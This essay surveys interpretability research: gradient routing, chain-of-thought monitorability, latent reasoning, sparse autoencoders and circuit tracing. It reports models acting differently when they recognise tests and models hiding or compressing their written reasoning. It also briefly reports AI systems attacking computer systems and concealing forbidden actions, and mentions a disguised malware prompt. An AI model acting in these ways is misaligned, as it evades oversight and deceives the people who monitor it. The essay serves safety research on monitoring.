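In all these models, training determines which part learns what, and people look for the meaning afterwards. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) lets the developer choose which part learns what. The method changes how the model learns, but not how it computes its predictions. For each piece of training data, a *mask* multiplies the learning signal that passes through each chosen part of the network. A mask of 1 lets the part learn normally from that data, and a mask of 0 stops the signal. For texts about viruses, a developer could set the mask to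 0 everywhere except in one group of neurons, so that only that group and the weights feeding it learn from those texts.

The researchers first tried this on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraws them. They sent the learning signal for digits 0 to 4 to one half of those numbers and the signal for 5 to 9 to the other half. A new decoder given only the second half could redraw 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for any digit from 0 to 4.

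They then trained a language model with 303 million weights and routed the learning signal for the word "California" to a single number in the hidden state. Increasing that number made the model write about California. The words most closely tied to the number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed. They call this *absorption*, meaning that a part trained on a few labelled examples also learns related material.

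Absorption matters most for deleting knowledge. The obvious way to keep a model ignorant of something is to leave it out of the training data, but labels are incomplete, so some of the material gets through. With gradient routing, the chosen part may absorb the unlabelled material too, and the developer can then delete it. The procedure has three steps:

1. Add extra neurons to certain layers.
2. Train the whole model from scratch, but on chosen words in the texts to be forgotten, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, even below zero, so that the extra neurons do most of the learning.
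3. Delete the extra neurons and briefly retrain the model on the remaining texts to repair the damage.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. They report that when only some of those stories were labelled, their method removed knowledge of forests and trees better than every alternative they tried, including leaving the labelled stories out of training. They also applied it to a model with 700 million weights. They count knowledge as removed only if a little further training does not easily bring it back. Such training often restores knowledge that developers have tried to suppress in a finished model.

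Absorption also makes it hard to choose exactly what a deletion removes. If "California" absorbs "Oregon", a part meant for dangerous virology may absorb ordinary virology too, so a developer who deletes that part has to measure what else the model lost.

Later methods with the same aim give chosen sources their own weights or routes, so that developers can disable or update them after training. Ley and colleagues cite Shilov and colleagues (2025) and Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan's *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) as examples.

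Cloud and colleagues argue that people don't need to understand a whole network if they can control the few properties that matter for safety, such as hazardous knowledge or a capacity for deception. This approach relies much less on interpretability than the other designs do. The developer knows where the routed knowledge is and can test the model without it, but the computation there and in the rest of the network remains as hard to read as before. The approach also requires someone to name the dangerous property in advance and find at least some training data that shows it, which is easier for virology than for deception.

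## Written reasoning as a readable intermediate step

Most of the designs so far exist only in small research models. Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, already have one intermediate variable that anyone can read. This is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write out before answering. Developers adopted it because it improved the answers, so it is the obvious counterexample to the belief that readable models must be weaker. Unlike a concept bottleneck, a chain of thought has no labels to train against, and nothing checks that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean.

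### What writing adds to capability

Developers train reasoning models largely by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, and training makes that text more likely if the answer was right. In the purest form of this training, the reward depends only on the answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that training then shapes the chain of thought much as it shapes a hidden state, only through its effect on the result.

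One way to measure the benefit of written reasoning is a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that it gets right half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that the horizon of models that have to answer at once has doubled about once a year. An earlier study of software tasks, in which models could write out their reasoning, found that the horizon doubled every 182 days. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but Redwood Research attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

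A large gain in capability can therefore come with a readable variable. These figures compare writing out the reasoning only with answering immediately, so they don't show whether words are the best medium for it. A model that took the same number of steps in unreadable vectors might do even better.

### Why long computations pass through the text

In a transformer, information moves up through the layers and forward to later positions in the text, but it can't move back down. The model can get a result from the top layer to the bottom layer only by writing it as a token, which it then reads as input.

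An imaginary model has four layers, each able to do one step of arithmetic. Its task is to start at 7 and apply a rule 12 times: halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1. Each step needs the result of the one before, so the model can do only four steps before it has to write down its result so far.

| Pass through the layers | Reads | Works out silently | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
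| First | 7 | 22, 11, 34 | 17 |
| Second | 17 | 52, 26, 13 | 40 |
| Third | 40 | 20, 10, 5 | 16 |

The answer is 16. A reader sees the intermediate results 17 and 40, which is enough to check the work, but nine of the twelve results never appear.

A plain sum is different because each layer can do many additions at once. To add 3, 8, 5, 1, 9, 2, 6 and 4, the first layer adds them in pairs to get 11, 6, 11 and 10. The second gets 17 and 21, and the third gets 38. A person would do seven additions in a row, but this model needs three rounds and writes only the answer. With its fourth layer, it could add 16 numbers. So a task that takes a person a long time may need no written reasoning.

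Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this into a measurement. *Opaque serial depth* is the longest chain of simple operations, such as one addition or one multiplication, between two points that people can read. Adding up *n* numbers counts as log₂ *n* operations, as in the example. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, with *T* tokens of text, the depth is at most

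11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

or 11,662 at the longest text the model accepts. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20. The smallest Gemma 3 has a limit of 4,490. Nobody knows how many of these operations make up one step of reasoning, so the figures are useful for comparing designs but not for deciding which tasks a model can do silently.

The argument has some support from theory. If widely believed conjectures hold, a computer can solve some problems in reasonable time that no shallow circuit can solve, however much it does in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that one form of planning is such a problem.

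### How much current models do without writing

Text that contains no reasoning can also help a model compute in parallel. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats...* describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition problems immediately. Putting filler such as "1 2 3" before the answer raised its score from 45 to 51 per cent. The filler gives the layers more positions to process at the same time, though it adds no sequential steps, and a reader can't learn from it how the model got its answer.

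The amount of reasoning models can do without writing it down has grown quickly with the newest releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) of how well models do competition mathematics without written reasoning. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes, against 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If the figure is right, the time horizon doubled about three times between the two models, which would have taken three years at the pace Redwood Research found on its own tasks.

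Depth alone probably doesn't explain such jumps. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that hidden depth in open-weight models mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. The architecture limits how much serial work a model can do without writing it out, but a model may be far below that limit and learn to do more. Their measure can't detect such learning, because they designed it to depend on the architecture, training recipe and deployment set-up, and not to change with ordinary reinforcement learning.

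### Whether the answer depends on the text

The most direct test is to alter a model's written steps and then let it continue to an answer, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (September 2026) does. The models answered easy questions correctly whatever the altered steps contained, but on hard questions they followed the steps even when these were wrong. Within one set of exam questions, the effect was seven times larger in some subjects than in others, and it depended far more on how hard a question was for the model than on how the researchers had altered the text. These results support the serial-depth argument, at least in outline. In Madsen and colleagues' terms, the chain of thought has nativeness on hard tasks and may lack it on easy ones.

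A model's answer can depend both on its written reasoning and on something the reasoning leaves out. To test for this, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and keep the cases where the model switches to B. Then they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and family predicted this rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to the user's opinion 53.9 per cent of the time.

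The measurement is unreliable. When Young compared three ways of classifying the same cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. But final answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning, which may explain some of the gap.

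Researchers also disagree about what it means when a model's written reasoning doesn't mention a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that checking for particular words can mislead. This is partly right, since any explanation omits something. But a patient who learns that a remark about a professor changed the advice from the doctor's software would reasonably want the explanation to include that remark.

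### Hints too hard to use silently

Hints of this kind are easy to understand, so a model can use one within a single pass without needing to write about it. The evaluation organisation METR changed the test to deal with this. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* uses mathematics problems that the model got wrong in all ten tries, with whole-number answers that are unlikely to be guessed. If the model is right after seeing a clue, it must have used the clue.

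METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One is a note that the expected answer is 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056. To find out which clues needed written reasoning, METR asked each model to solve them without writing anything out first. If a model almost never could solve a clue this way, METR counted that clue as requiring written reasoning.

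Across 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. The serial-depth argument implies that some information about the clue must pass through the text, but not that people will be able to follow that text. The finding is therefore evidence that the models were using words with their ordinary meanings.

But the standard was lenient. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful because the steps are there, even though the model's account of where they came from is false. When METR required the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on hard clues. The text therefore recorded the calculation well, but was less reliable about why the model was doing it.

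METR ran the test on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, which are all old models now. It used an unnatural prompt to make them use the clues, because without it Claude Sonnet 3.7 usually ignored them. The prompt may also have made the models more likely to write about the clues.

### Nothing fixes the meaning of the words

Steerling's training compares each concept with a label, however rough, but reasoning text has no label. Its words keep their ordinary meaning because the model first learned to predict text written by people, a tendency that Korbak and colleagues call a "natural language prior". Reinforcement learning then rewards whatever text leads to good answers, so it doesn't favour English over abbreviations or private meanings that work equally well.

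Other training pressures can change the text. A penalty on length encourages the model to leave steps out. Grading the reasoning, for instance to keep it free of offensive content, may teach the model to write acceptable reasoning without changing how it reaches the answer. Training the model to give final answers that please people can also affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

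Astra shows some of this drift. AISI could generally understand its raw reasoning, but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. OpenAI reports that Astra's chains of thought are shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, more often empty, and less informative about what the model did. Most of the difference disappears when texts of the same length are compared. It remains in one set of health questions, where a patient's stated opinion shifts Astra's answers but the written reasons look independent of that opinion.

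Astra is also much better at following instructions about how to write its reasoning. In one test, users asked models to write their reasoning under a constraint, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. Among reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra met the constraint in 60.9 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 1.7 per cent. When asked to think about anything except a trivia question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly, so the written text was not a step in computing the answer.

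Astra seems able to control its written reasoning only when it doesn't need the text. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated writing. The company is fairly confident it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning text, and is still investigating why Astra's control over that text increased during reinforcement learning.

### Models that reason in vectors

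A token chosen from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries about 17 bits of information. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, has room for 65,536 bits. Converting the hidden state into a token after every pass discards most of that information, which gives developers a reason to skip the conversion. Researchers call reasoning without this step *latent reasoning*.

Coconut, an early design described in *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026), feeds the model's hidden state directly back in as the next input. In the example above, the model would pass 17 and 40 back to its first layer as vectors, and a reader would see only 16. Unless people can decode the vectors, the model's opaque serial depth is multiplied by the number of these silent steps. A thousand steps would raise the upper limit on Gemma 3 27B's opaque serial depth from under 12,000 to nearly 12 million.

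A *looped transformer* makes a smaller change by running the same block of layers several times before it writes each token. If the four-layer model ran its layers twice, it could do eight steps per token, so it would write 40 but not 17. As the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka points out, looping alone does not remove the chain of thought, and making an ordinary model larger would also reduce the need for one. However, if the early loops for a later token can use the results of late loops for earlier tokens, a hidden chain can continue from one token to the next, beyond the per-token limit.

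Looped language models are still mostly small. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) examines eight of them and reports that several groups have released models with 1 to 3.5 billion weights. These perform very well for their size. More loops should improve their performance, but *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes this improvement as unreliable. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. If similar savings hold for frontier models, written reasoning will put models at a disadvantage in capability compared with latent reasoning, though not compared with no reasoning.

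Astra may be the first test, since Kahn reports that OpenAI used looping in part of the model. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, replied that OpenAI had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible, and that he expected chains of thought to become harder to monitor for reasons unrelated to architecture. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its text. Outsiders can't check either statement without knowing the design.

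Even when a model's design is known, its opaque serial depth depends on which intermediate steps count as readable. DiffusionGemma is a Google model that, like Steerling, fills in many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that the model's opaque serial depth is 1.1 times that of the matching ordinary Gemma model if people can read the drafts between rounds, and 28.6 times if they can't.

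### What developers have said about keeping it

Korbak and colleagues, who include Pachocki and researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called written reasoning a useful but fragile opportunity. They did not claim it gives a complete account of what a model computes. They asked developers to measure how informative it is, publish the results, and consider them when choosing an architecture or deciding whether to release a model. They did not ask for an unconditional promise to avoid training the reasoning directly, because such training might turn out to make models safer.

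Developers have partly done the first two. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all report some evidence on whether people can follow their models' reasoning, but they define and measure this differently. None of the three reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Google DeepMind has described Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as legible and informative but harder to monitor than its past models' reasoning. Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, although scores are improving in its more powerful models.

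Only one release so far bears on the third request. OpenAI measured a substantial decline in this property in Astra, published the result, and released the model on the grounds that it was better behaved than its predecessor. OpenAI calls preserving the property a core research goal and says it will not accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It has not said what the limit is. It also says that future monitoring could use the model's internal activations instead of written reasoning, which would bring back the problem of interpreting hidden states.

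## Tracing circuits in an ordinary model after training

If written reasoning becomes less informative, people who want to know how a frontier model works will need post-hoc explanations of its hidden states. Rudin advises against relying on such explanations in high-stakes decisions. Circuit tracing is the best-known attempt to produce them. Anthropic published the method in March 2025 and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, its small commercial model at the time.

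### Sparse autoencoders

Circuit tracing grew out of the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that researchers train on the hidden states of a finished model. Its encoder turns a hidden state *x* into a long list of activations, most of them zero. Its decoder has a direction *d* for each activation and adds up the results:

x ≈ x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

In the simplest version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

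The first term penalises errors in rebuilding *x*, and the second penalises many or large activations. The three arrows for "football", "French" and "poetry" show why the second term is needed. A French text about football has the hidden state (0.5, 0.87). Activations of (1, 1, 0) rebuild it, but so do (2, 2, 1), because equal amounts of the three arrows cancel. The penalty is 2λ for (1, 1, 0) and 5λ for (2, 2, 1), so training favours (1, 1, 0), where the "poetry" activation is zero.

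The autoencoder learns the directions from millions of hidden states, often 32 directions for every dimension. Researchers call each direction a feature and label it by looking at the text that activates it. They hope these are the directions the model itself uses, but training optimizes only for rebuilding the hidden states accurately with few active features.

An autoencoder describes the hidden state at one point, but not how the next layer changes it. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out that a feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own activation function. Circuits traced through a feed-forward layer therefore become too large to handle. A *transcoder* avoids this by learning to produce nearly the same output as the layer from the same input, using sparse features instead of the original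 neurons.

### The replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used *cross-layer transcoders*, whose features read the hidden state at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here a_ℓ holds the feature activations at layer ℓ, E_ℓ is the encoder, and each D is a decoder from one layer to another. JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Training makes ŷ_ℓ match the real feed-forward output at each layer while keeping few features active.

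Features in a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers, which shortens the chains that people have to read. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders showed a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in the first layer. But if the original model passes the information through seven steps, the shorter path misdescribes how the model works.

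Replacing all the feed-forward layers with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because the researchers left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent.

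A model that agrees with the original half the time can't explain it reliably. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model, which adds an error term wherever the transcoder is inaccurate and copies the original's attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors. The local model's output then matches the original's exactly, but as with Steerling's residual, this is true by definition and doesn't show that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

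### From Dallas to Austin

With attention and scaling fixed, the influence of one feature on another is simple multiplication. The results form an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of the connection from a source *s* to a target *t* is

A = a_s × w

where a_s is the activation of the source and *w* is the weight between the two. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming connections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature receives 3.2 from "Dallas", 0.3 from "state" and 0.4 from error terms, and has a threshold of 1. The total is 3.9, so the feature is active. Without "Dallas" the total would be 0.7, and the feature would be off.

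Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A pruning program keeps only the nodes and connections that most influence the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand and name the groups.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it might have worked out the state first. The simplified graph contained the second route:

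```
"Dallas"   →  "Texas"          ↘
                                  "say Austin"  →  Austin
"capital"  →  "say a capital"  ↗
```

A shortcut that bypassed "Texas" also contributed to the answer. To check the route through "Texas", the researchers returned to the original model and suppressed groups of features by pushing their activations below zero. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

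They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

This last result is the most convincing. During an intervention, the program holds the edited values fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that the direct effects on features before that layer match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual answer, which are not guaranteed to match. They had also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects.

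Texas appears nowhere in the prompt or the answer, so someone reading only the text could not have known about this step. Circuit tracing can also reveal things its users did not expect. Lindsey and colleagues studied a couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, and changing them at that point changed the final word. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

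### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism. The published examples are the successes, so they aren't typical of what the method finds.

Many of the failures occur because the graphs take the original attention patterns as given and do not explain them. If a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" caused this, but not that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

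Error terms can also hide the whole computation. In one example, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost every node on the disguised words was an error term, so nobody could trace the source of the refusal. The transcoder was trained on ordinary text and was likely to do badly on such a strange prompt. This is a serious weakness for safety work because attackers often write strange prompts on purpose.

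A graph normally shows only active features, but an inactive feature may be the important one. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which other features suppress when the question concerns a familiar name. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher has to know which feature should have been active but wasn't.

The features are also often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders generally made this worse.

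Researchers can mislabel a feature even in arithmetic, where they can check it on every possible sum. One feature detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, but the team, looking only at examples of text, thought it detected any sum ending in 5. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

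The broadest test disturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew with each further layer, and after many layers the sizes of the effects no longer matched. A graph is therefore better evidence about a single step than about a long chain, unless someone has tested the chain separately.

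### Autoencoders with random parts

A more basic doubt is whether the features are real. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested this on artificial data with known features. They made each hidden state, a list of 100 numbers, by adding together an average of 20 directions from a known set of 3,200. Some directions were much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each captured about 71 per cent of the variation in these states, but three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth found 43 per cent.

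When every direction was equally common, the fourth kind found 99.9 per cent of them, while one of the others found 3 out of 3,200. Reconstruction can therefore be good even when almost all the features are wrong, though good reconstruction doesn't always mean that they are.

In ordinary language models nobody knows the true features, so the researchers compared trained autoencoders with versions in which one half was random. One baseline froze the decoder's directions at random values, and another froze the encoder. A third, "soft-frozen", let each direction move but required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On the paper's headline figures, the baselines nearly matched full training:

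| Test | Fully trained | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting activations from a written label | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These figures make the baselines look more random than they are. In Gemma 2 2B, the main model tested, the hidden state has 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. But a soft-frozen direction can stay within its limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 with something it has learned. The baselines with strictly frozen parts did much worse on reconstruction (0.58 and 0.60) and on editing facts (about 0.6), even though their other half was trained. They stayed close only at detecting concepts, which suggests that this is a poor test, because with tens of thousands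 of features, one will often match a concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a judgment of the method itself, and they did not test transcoders. Their editing result still matters for the Dallas experiment, because both experiments swapped features to change the model's answer. When Korznikov and colleagues replaced the features for Paris with those for Tokyo, the model placed Paris in Japan. However, a training procedure selected which features to swap, so it could use any combination that worked. Lindsey and colleagues chose features by their labels, and the model then gave the answer they had predicted. Repeating the Dallas experiment with a half-random transcoder would show how much this difference matters.

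### The pragmatic case

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind worked on sparse autoencoders for much of 2024 and then gave them lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), they say they lost time by measuring progress through reconstruction error, because nobody knew what a given error meant for practical use. They had predicted that a classifier built on sparse features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model, but they were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

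The team concluded that completely reverse engineering a model was still far from possible, and saw no sign that inherently interpretable models would become cheap enough to use at the frontier. The team now starts from a safety problem, chooses a task on current models that measures progress on that problem, and tries the simplest method first.

The main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the hidden states associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not produce a better one.

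The example shows that a simple tool can expose a broken test even if nobody understands the whole model. The 8 per cent is harder to interpret. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that a core difficulty in such work is telling a real change in test awareness from a side effect of the edit. A better understanding of the model would help researchers distinguish the two.

### The ambitious case

Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's weight-sparse paper, argued the opposite the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares current methods to looking for a software bug by printing one value at a time. A programmer who switches to a debugger can inspect everything, and often finds several wrong assumptions at once. Full understanding would also be more likely to carry over to future systems, whereas a fix that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning.

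Gao argues that this research can measure its progress too, for example by replacing a feature with its written explanation and checking whether the model still performs well. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao sees this as evidence that the field has plenty of room to improve. The zero scores also show how far the field is from its goal, and support Nanda's view that the work may not produce useful results in time.

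One reader replied that being certain of an answer about a model also requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere that would change it, which would mean knowing the entire model. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* also expresses doubt that a terabyte of weights has an explanation short enough for people to grasp. These objections are strong against the goal of understanding a model completely, but weaker against Gao's debugger, which only has to show a programmer the relevant part.

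Another reader defended Gao by arguing that pragmatic tools are limited, because a model trained to avoid setting off a detector may learn to hide the behaviour. Someone who understands the cause of the behaviour could correct it directly, and that understanding might also be harder to evade. Neither side has shown how large this advantage would be in a frontier model.

### Audits in 2026

Anthropic has since moved in the pragmatic direction. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, it used *natural language autoencoders* in its audit of the model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the language model turns a hidden state into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Both copies are trained with reinforcement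 learning to make the rebuilt state match the original closely.

The descriptions revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its text. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods, which was necessary because the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true or readable. The two copies could in principle learn to use ordinary words as a private code, much as "fur" and "tail" came to encode the difference between cats and dogs.

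A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers by averaging how small changes there affect later computation. In preliminary work in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps a model uses.

Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* of 3 December 2026 explicitly described a change of direction by Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards other ways of describing what happens inside a model.

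Two of Lindsey's reasons for the change concern the models themselves. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so developers have more need to monitor hidden states. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this. The team now aims to detect misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words, find the causes of unwanted behaviour, and continue basic research. This change comes from the people who took circuit tracing furthest, as Lindsey was also the lead author of the Claude 3.5 Haiku study.

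### Explaining the models people use

The main advantage of post-hoc methods is that investigators can apply them to the model whose behaviour they want to explain, such as Claude. Steerling's concept layer can explain part of Steerling's output, but it can't show why another company's model broke into a computer. Among the built-in designs, only OpenAI's preliminary bridges offer this advantage. Outsiders can also trace circuits in models with public weights, using tools Anthropic has released. Researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations have worked with Anthropic to replicate and extend the method.

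Madsen and colleagues object that all such tools explain a model that was not trained to make the explanation a valid way to read or change it. The objection applies to much of the evidence from circuit tracing. The researchers suppressed features by setting their activations to negative values, which never occur in normal use. The model may never have encountered such a state in training, so part of the effect could come from how unusual the state is. Korznikov and colleagues' results on artificial data also support the criticism that sparse features can reconstruct a hidden state without matching its real components.

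But an explanation can be correct even if the model wasn't trained for it. An unfamiliar hidden state might well have made Claude 3.5 Haiku write nonsense, but it was unlikely to produce "Sacramento" by accident. The objection is a good reason to test each post-hoc claim, but not to reject one that has passed a test as specific as this.

Training a model to be interpretable can make the evidence for its explanations harder to judge. Guide Labs trained Steerling to respond when someone injects a concept, so its later responses partly reflect that training. Circuit tracing doesn't change the original model's weights, so an intervention tests the network that people use. Researchers could also apply circuit tracing to the transformer beneath Steerling's concept layer.

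## How much capability is given up, and whether the frontier is in reach

Circuit tracing doesn't reduce the performance of the model under study, because researchers leave its weights unchanged. Designing a model to be interpretable does change it, and usually lowers its performance somewhat. The table compares the main cases and gives each drop in performance in the units its researchers used.

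| Design | Largest version tested | Compared with | Measured loss of performance | What people can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list (CORELS) | 3 or 4 rules | COMPAS | None | The whole calculation |
| Concept bottleneck for birds | 112 concepts | Ordinary image network | 2.4 to 6.8 points of accuracy | The step from concepts to species |
| Backpack | 170 million weights | Transformer with 124 million | None in perplexity, but 37% more weights | The final sum of word senses |
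| PRISM | 1.6 billion weights | Ordinary model of the same size | 2 to 5% higher loss | The final sum of prototypes |
| MONET | 4.1 billion weights | Ordinary models of similar size | 0.6 to 1.7 points on benchmarks | Which experts handle each token |
| Steerling-8B | 8 billion weights | Six open models, none a close match | 6 points below their average; the concept layer's share is unknown | The final sum of concepts |
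| SoLU with LayerNorm | 50 billion weights | Ordinary models | Almost none | 42% of sampled neurons, against 33% |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Dense models of equal ability | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Circuits for chosen tasks |
| Written reasoning | Frontier models | Answering at once | None; a large gain | The steps the model writes out |
| Circuit tracing | Claude 3.5 Haiku | – | None | Part of the mechanism, for about a quarter of prompts |

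Most of the designs that give up little capability make only the last step of the computation readable. Weight sparsity does the most to make the middle of the network readable, but it gives up far more capability than anything else in the table. SoLU and MONET also change the middle and give up little, but they make it only somewhat easier to read. The rule list is readable throughout because people had already done the hard part when they chose the columns of its input data.

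The ACL survey by Gao and colleagues refers to an "alignment tax" on models with built-in concepts but does not measure it. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that interpretable designs can stay competitive at scale. They base this partly on mixture-of-experts models, which are often hard to interpret. They also cite Codebook Features, which rebuilds each hidden state from a few vectors in a learned list, but note that researchers have tested it only on relatively small models.

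### Converting a gap in loss into compute

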